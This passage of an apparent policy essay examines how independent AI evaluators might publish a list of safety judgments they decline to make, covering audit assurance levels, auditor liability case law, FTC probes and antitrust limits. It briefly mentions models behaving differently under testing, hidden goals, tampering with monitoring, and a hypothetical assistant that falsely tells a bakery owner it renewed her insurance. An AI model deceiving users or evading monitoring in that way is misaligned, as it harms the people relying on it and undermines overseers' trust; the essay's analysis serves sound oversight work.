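| 3 (high) | Years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
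| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; hardware compromised before delivery |

They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, given enough investment. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI would meet the minimum length for level 2, but Transluce's six weeks would not.

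The levels would help a regulator compare two reports that use similar words. They also let auditors do useful work now and explain what they could do with more money and access, whereas a refusal alone gives nobody a reason to pay for a better audit.

But the higher levels mainly protect against deception by the company. An auditor at level 4 could be almost certain that a developer had hidden no training runs and still not know whether the model behaved differently in tests. None of the example conclusions is that a model is safe or will never deceive. Even for level 4, Brundage and colleagues warn that no system of checks "provides absolute guarantees".

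Evaluators could use both the list and the assurance levels. The list would rule out some conclusions at every level, and each substitute statement would carry a level. The reply about Model A would be level 1, since the evaluator had three weeks and took Northfield's word that the version tested was the one customers use. The evaluator would have to state these limits explicitly, because readers tend to overrate the weaker grades of assurance.

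### Revising the list

Each ground for declining calls for a different kind of evidence before evaluators remove an entry. If the problem is a lack of criteria, a standards body should publish some, and several evaluators should apply them separately to the same evidence and reach similar verdicts. Brundage and colleagues want someone to measure how often auditors agree in this way. If the problem is a lack of evidence, a new method should first work on models that its inventors did not build. Evaluators could narrow the entry on hidden goals, for example, once a method reliably exposed goals that a rival team had planted. If the decision belongs to someone else, only a law that gives it to the evaluator can remove that ground. The FRONTIER Act would do this for licensed evaluators, but they would still need criteria for weighing benefits against deaths.

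Evaluators should review the list at least every six months, since models can change greatly in that time. For permanent entries, such as the one on "never deceive", they need to review only the wording and substitutes. They should publish every version with the reasons for each change.

A shared list would do more than a private one to prevent opinion shopping. The AI Evaluator Forum, which already recommends baseline terms for evaluators' contracts, could maintain it until there is an official oversight body. Developers should be able to comment on the list but not approve it. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that its own method could become "compliance theatre" if a developer alone set a central part of it, because the audit would then permit only the claims the developer already wanted to make.

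Evaluators should apply each change to the list only to evaluations that begin after they publish it. TÜV SÜD's engineers lowered their minimum after calculating that the Brumadinho dam would fail the usual one. An evaluator under similar pressure could drop an entry to please a developer, or add one to avoid reporting bad news. If a method fails halfway through an evaluation, the evaluator can explain the failure in its report and propose a new entry afterwards.

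## Who is accountable when an evaluator declines

Suppose a regulator asks an evaluator whether Model A, the office assistant made by the fictional company Northfield, will ever deceive its users. The evaluator declines to answer, the regulator approves the model and Northfield sells it. Six months later, Model A tells a bakery owner that it has renewed her fire insurance, although its own record shows that the payment failed. The bakery burns down and she loses $2 million.

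The evaluator can say that it never called the model honest. The regulator can say that the evaluator raised no objection, and Northfield can say that independent experts tested the model. All three statements could be true. A published list of declined judgments would not have saved the bakery, but it would change what people can hold each party to:

| Party | Without a list | With a list and a substitute statement |
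|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The accuracy of whatever it chose to report | The accuracy of its figure for deception, and its promise not to call any model safe |
| Northfield | Its product and its advertising, which can hint that the evaluator approved the model | The same, but the evaluator's own list contradicts the hint |
| Regulator | Very little, since it can say it relied on the evaluator | Its reasons for accepting the risk that the evaluator reported |
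| Bakery owner | She has to find out what each party knew | She can cite a public record, but will probably still have to sue Northfield |

### The case for a list

When an evaluator lists the questions it declines to answer, the regulator has to decide openly whether a risk is acceptable. For example, the evaluator might report that Model A could deceive users in up to 0.16 percent of similar tasks, having already said that it never judges whether such a rate is acceptable. An official who approves the model then needs their own reason, which might be a good one, such as that human assistants mislead their employers more often.

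Legislators can question the official about that reason, and a court may be able to review it. But the bakery owner will rarely get money from the regulator. American federal law, for instance, bars most damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions.

A list of questions the evaluator will not answer also makes it harder for a developer to present a test as a certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An evaluator with a list would have to withhold that statement if Northfield's summary said "independently verified as safe".

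If evaluators share the list, Northfield would get the same refusal from each of them, but it could still buy a safety verdict from a consulting firm outside the profession. A regulator can address this by announcing that it will disregard such verdicts, whoever signs them.

### Who can sue over a professional's mistake

Evaluators already have a good deal of protection from lawsuits by strangers who lose money, which weakens the possible objection that the list mainly protects evaluators from being sued.

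The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) reviews the American rules, beginning with the New York case *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). A lender had lent $165,000 to a company whose audited balance sheet showed a net worth of $1 million, when the company was insolvent. The auditors had supplied 32 numbered copies of their opinion and knew the company would show them to people it did business with, but had never heard of this lender. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the lender could sue for fraud but not for carelessness, because otherwise one slip could make auditors liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

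Cardozo had earlier ruled against a public weigher who gave a buyer of beans a certificate with the wrong weight. The certificate's only purpose was to inform that buyer, whereas the auditors' opinion could have gone to anyone.

Many American courts follow a middle course from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars. Under that rule, someone who carelessly supplies false information is liable only to the people they mean to guide, or know their client means to guide, and only for the kind of transaction they had in mind. If a client tells an auditor that it needs the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor may be liable to whichever bank makes the loan. If the client asks for an ordinary annual audit, the auditor is generally not liable to a bank that relies on it, even though auditors know banks read such reports.

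California adopted this rule in *Bily*. Investors in Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, had lost their money after Arthur Young gave the company's 1982 accounts a clean opinion. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert calculated a loss of more than $3 million. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for the firm's negligence, and the court overturned the award. The court reasoned that an auditor plays a secondary role but is often the only defendant with money left, and so could face liability far out of proportion to its fault.

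English law reached a similar position in *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had lost over £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty because they did not know that Caparo existed or what it was using the accounts for.

Auditors can lose this protection by giving assurances in conversation. *Liability of auditors* (Huntley and Mirchandani, 1996) cites *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995) as proof that *Caparo* does not always protect them. An audit partner had told a bidder in a meeting that he stood by the accounts, and the High Court held the firm liable. An AI evaluator could take on the same kind of duty by telling Northfield's insurer on the phone that Model A "looks fine". A list of questions to decline gives the evaluator's staff a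 ready answer when they are asked for such assurances.

Under these rules, the bakery owner would probably have no claim against the evaluator even without a list. She is one of perhaps millions of users, and she may never have seen the report. Unlike Osborne's investors, she can sue Northfield, the company that made the product, as long as it is still in business.

Evaluators are more exposed to liability when they have a "public duty" to give information. Under section 552(3), which the court quoted in *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*, someone with such a duty can be liable to everyone it is meant to protect. A law that required evaluators to report to a regulator for the benefit of users might therefore let users sue over a careless report. Lawmakers should decide whether they want this result and write their decision into the law.

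The other situation is physical injury, where courts are more willing to find a duty of care. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed such a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. An evaluator that wrongly certified a medical model might be in a similar position, which is another reason not to certify one without good evidence.

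### How far a disclaimer protects

English courts have treated disclaimers differently depending on who relied on the advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable reference about a customer's finances "without responsibility". An advertising agency relied on it and lost money, and the House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor who had also disclaimed responsibility missed a dangerous defect in a modest house. The House of Lords would not let him use the disclaimer against the buyer, because he knew she would probably rely on his report and it was unreasonable to make her bear the loss.

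The bank and the surveyor each made a statement and tried to disclaim responsibility for it, whereas an evaluator with a list of declined judgments makes no statement on the listed questions. The evaluator is still responsible for what it does report. If it reports that its checker caught 180 of 200 planted deceptions when the true number was 120, the list gives it no defence against someone who was entitled to rely on that figure, because the list does not cover it.

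The objection is stronger if an evaluator publishes only the list, because the evaluator could then collect its fee, decline every difficult question and leave nothing precise enough for anyone to challenge. A list should therefore protect an evaluator only when it comes with substitute statements.

Too much liability would also do harm. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, would turn down the riskiest systems, where independent checks matter most. For example, an evaluator that earned $400,000 for an audit and faced a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion would have an expected cost of $1 million, so it would be sensible to refuse the job. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price.

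They propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They would design it to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. For example, if an evaluator did careful work on Model A, the bakery owner could lose her claim against the evaluator but should keep her claim against Northfield.

### Whether written warnings make jurors harsher

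An evaluator might still hesitate to write down its doubts, because a lawyer could later read them to a jury as proof that it knew about the danger. Accountants had the same worry about disclosing "critical audit matters", the especially difficult parts of an audit. American auditors of many public companies have had to describe these in their reports since 2019. Researchers tested how these disclosures affect people acting as jurors or otherwise judging auditors, and got conflicting results.

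Brasel, Doxey, Grenier and Reffett (2016), in *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, had participants judge an auditor that had failed to detect a fraud. Some read an audit report that identified the relevant part of the accounts as a critical matter. This made them less likely to blame the auditor, apparently because they thought investors could have foreseen the problem. But the report reduced blame only when the misstatement would otherwise have been hard to foresee.

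In *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, Kachelmeier, Rimkus, Schmidt and Valentine (2020) also found that participants held the auditor less responsible for an error in a hard-to-measure figure if the auditor's report had drawn attention to that figure.

Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski (2016) found the opposite in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability*. They varied the audit report and the precision of the accounting rule. When the rule was precise, disclosing a critical matter increased the auditor's liability, even if the matter was unrelated to the error.

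The results may differ because a warning shows jurors both that investors had notice of the problem and that the auditor knew where to look. Auditors normally have a good defence if they followed a precise rule, but a warning may weaken it by suggesting they should have done more. AI evaluators have few precise rules to follow, so they may currently have less of this protection to lose.

These experiments are only a rough guide to refusals. The auditors in them had given clean opinions on the accounts, so jurors could blame them for approving the accounts despite having doubts. An evaluator that declined to call Model A honest never gave its approval, and nobody seems to have tested how jurors would treat it.

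### The developer's own safety claims

If evaluators decline to call a model safe, the developer may be the only party calling it safe. American consumer-protection law partly addresses who is accountable, because a company that tells customers its product is safe can be liable if the claim misleads them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law, opened an investigation of leading AI companies in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It wants documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and the companies' marketing materials. These would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

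The FTC has confirmed that it is looking for possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not announced any finding against Anthropic or OpenAI.

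Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its first demands. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who accused the company of claiming that "ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone.

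An evaluator's list could be useful evidence in such a case. The FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. If Northfield advertised Model A as "independently tested and safe", the FTC could compare the advertisement with the evaluator's list and substitute statement. Those two documents would show that the test did not support the word "safe" and that Northfield had reason to know this.

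But these cases usually start after people have been hurt, and they can take years. Agencies also choose their targets. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and if it is right, misleading claims by other developers may get less attention. Evaluators' contracts should therefore give them the right to correct a developer publicly, without its permission, whenever it misrepresents their work. An evaluator could then answer Northfield's advertisement within days.

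*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation covers METR, an evaluator, as well as the developers. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cited a report that the agency plans to request information from METR. It is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its evidence. Either way, evaluators should expect investigators to read their files, and should record their reasons for declining a judgment when they decline it.

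### Silence and boilerplate

Another objection is that a list would silence the people who know most. METR and Apollo have staff inside leading AI companies, and if they decline to say whether a model is safe, commentators who have never seen its training will answer instead.

The draft list avoids most of this problem because an embedded evaluator could still report dangers and give a range for the risk. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October report would have stayed secret with or without a list, so evaluators need better publication rights more than they need permission to say "safe".

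The list would still prevent the public from hearing some well-founded judgments as verdicts. An expert who has spent four months inside a company may have a well-founded feeling that a model is fine but be unable to express it as a figure or a range. Losing such verdicts seems acceptable, because readers cannot distinguish a well-founded feeling from the wish to keep a client.

Lawyers might also paste the whole list into every report, and people would stop reading it. To avoid this, an evaluator could publish the list once and include in each report only the questions somebody asked, with the reason for declining and the substitute statement. A regulator can check for boilerplate by covering the model's name and seeing whether the substitute statement would fit any other model just as well. If it would, the regulator should send the statement back.

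### Whether evaluators may refuse together

Evaluators compete for work, and competition law restricts what competitors may agree not to sell. The closest warning is *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. A group of Indiana dentists adopted a rule against sending X-rays with insurance claims. The group was small, but its members were concentrated in a few places, and in two of those places insurers could not get the X-rays they asked for.

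The FTC ordered the dentists to stop, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The dentists had argued that insurers might look only at the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court replied that customers are entitled to decide what information they want, and that competitors may not withhold it because they think customers will use it badly. The dentists also claimed that state law supported their rule. The Court answered that even if a practice is illegal, competitors may not agree among themselves to prevent it.

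Evaluators who defended a joint list by saying that regulators would misread the word "safe" would be making much the same argument as the dentists. The list would also reduce their own legal risk. Because only a few evaluators have the skills to test the most advanced models, an agreement among four or five could cover most of the market.

However, the dentists withheld existing evidence, whereas evaluators using the draft list would hand over their evidence and withhold only a conclusion it could not support. Substitute statements would also give regulators more information, unlike the dentists' rule, which left insurers with less. Courts often accept professional standards that make a service more reliable, so a narrow list would have a good chance of surviving a challenge. A list that let evaluators keep test results from regulators would be much harder to defend.

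Evaluators could reduce the risk further by drafting the list in public, explaining the evidence behind each entry and letting each organisation decide whether to adopt it. They should not agree on prices or punish anyone who leaves. They could also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion before they start.

These precautions make the list less effective against opinion shopping, because an evaluator that is free to leave the agreement can sell the verdict that others refuse to give. The safest way to get a binding list is for lawmakers or a regulator to write it. Evaluators would then follow a public rule instead of a private agreement, and none could gain a client by breaking it.

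### Four safeguards

An evaluator could have a duty to tell the regulator which questions it declined, who asked them and why it declined. The duty would also cover jobs it refused and clients that replaced it, so the regulator would learn of cases like that of Potamos, the consultant that would not certify the Brumadinho dam. This would be a very small burden. An evaluator could give a vague reason to protect its relationship with the developer, but it would then have a false or incomplete statement on file with the regulator.

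**A mandatory substitute statement** does the most to stop evaluators from using a list of declined questions to avoid accountability. It could also pressure evaluators to invent a number, so the rule should let them reply that they have no useful measurement, as long as they explain what they would need to get one. If Model A's evaluator had given that reply, the regulator would at least have known that it was approving the model without evidence about deception.

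**Direct access to the regulator.** Evaluators should be able to speak to officials without the developer present and show them evidence that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues recommend that regulators receive the full audit report in some cases. An evaluator might say "it's probably safe" in private after refusing to write it down, so both sides should keep minutes, and the list of questions to decline should apply to conversations too.

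**A default consequence for the developer.** A refusal that changes nothing is easy for a developer to ignore, as Apollo's was. But an automatic penalty, like the one for an audit disclaimer, would push evaluators to sign anyway. The consequence should depend on the cause:

- If the developer withheld access, the release should wait until it provides the access.
- If the evaluator ran out of time, it should get one fixed extension, after which the regulator decides with the evidence it has.
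- If no evaluator could answer the question, the developer should face no penalty, and the regulator should decide on the basis of the substitute statement.

Developers and evaluators would sometimes disagree about why an evaluator declined. Northfield might say it gave the evaluator everything it reasonably needed, while the evaluator might say it could not test the version Northfield's own staff use. The regulator would have to settle such disputes quickly, or a developer could use them to wear down a small evaluator.

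Evaluators could adopt the first two safeguards now by writing them into their contracts. The other two need a regulator with enough staff to read the reports and the legal power to delay a release. Where no such regulator exists, large customers could impose a milder version of these two. For example, a government department could refuse to buy Model A until Northfield had given the evaluator the access it asked for.
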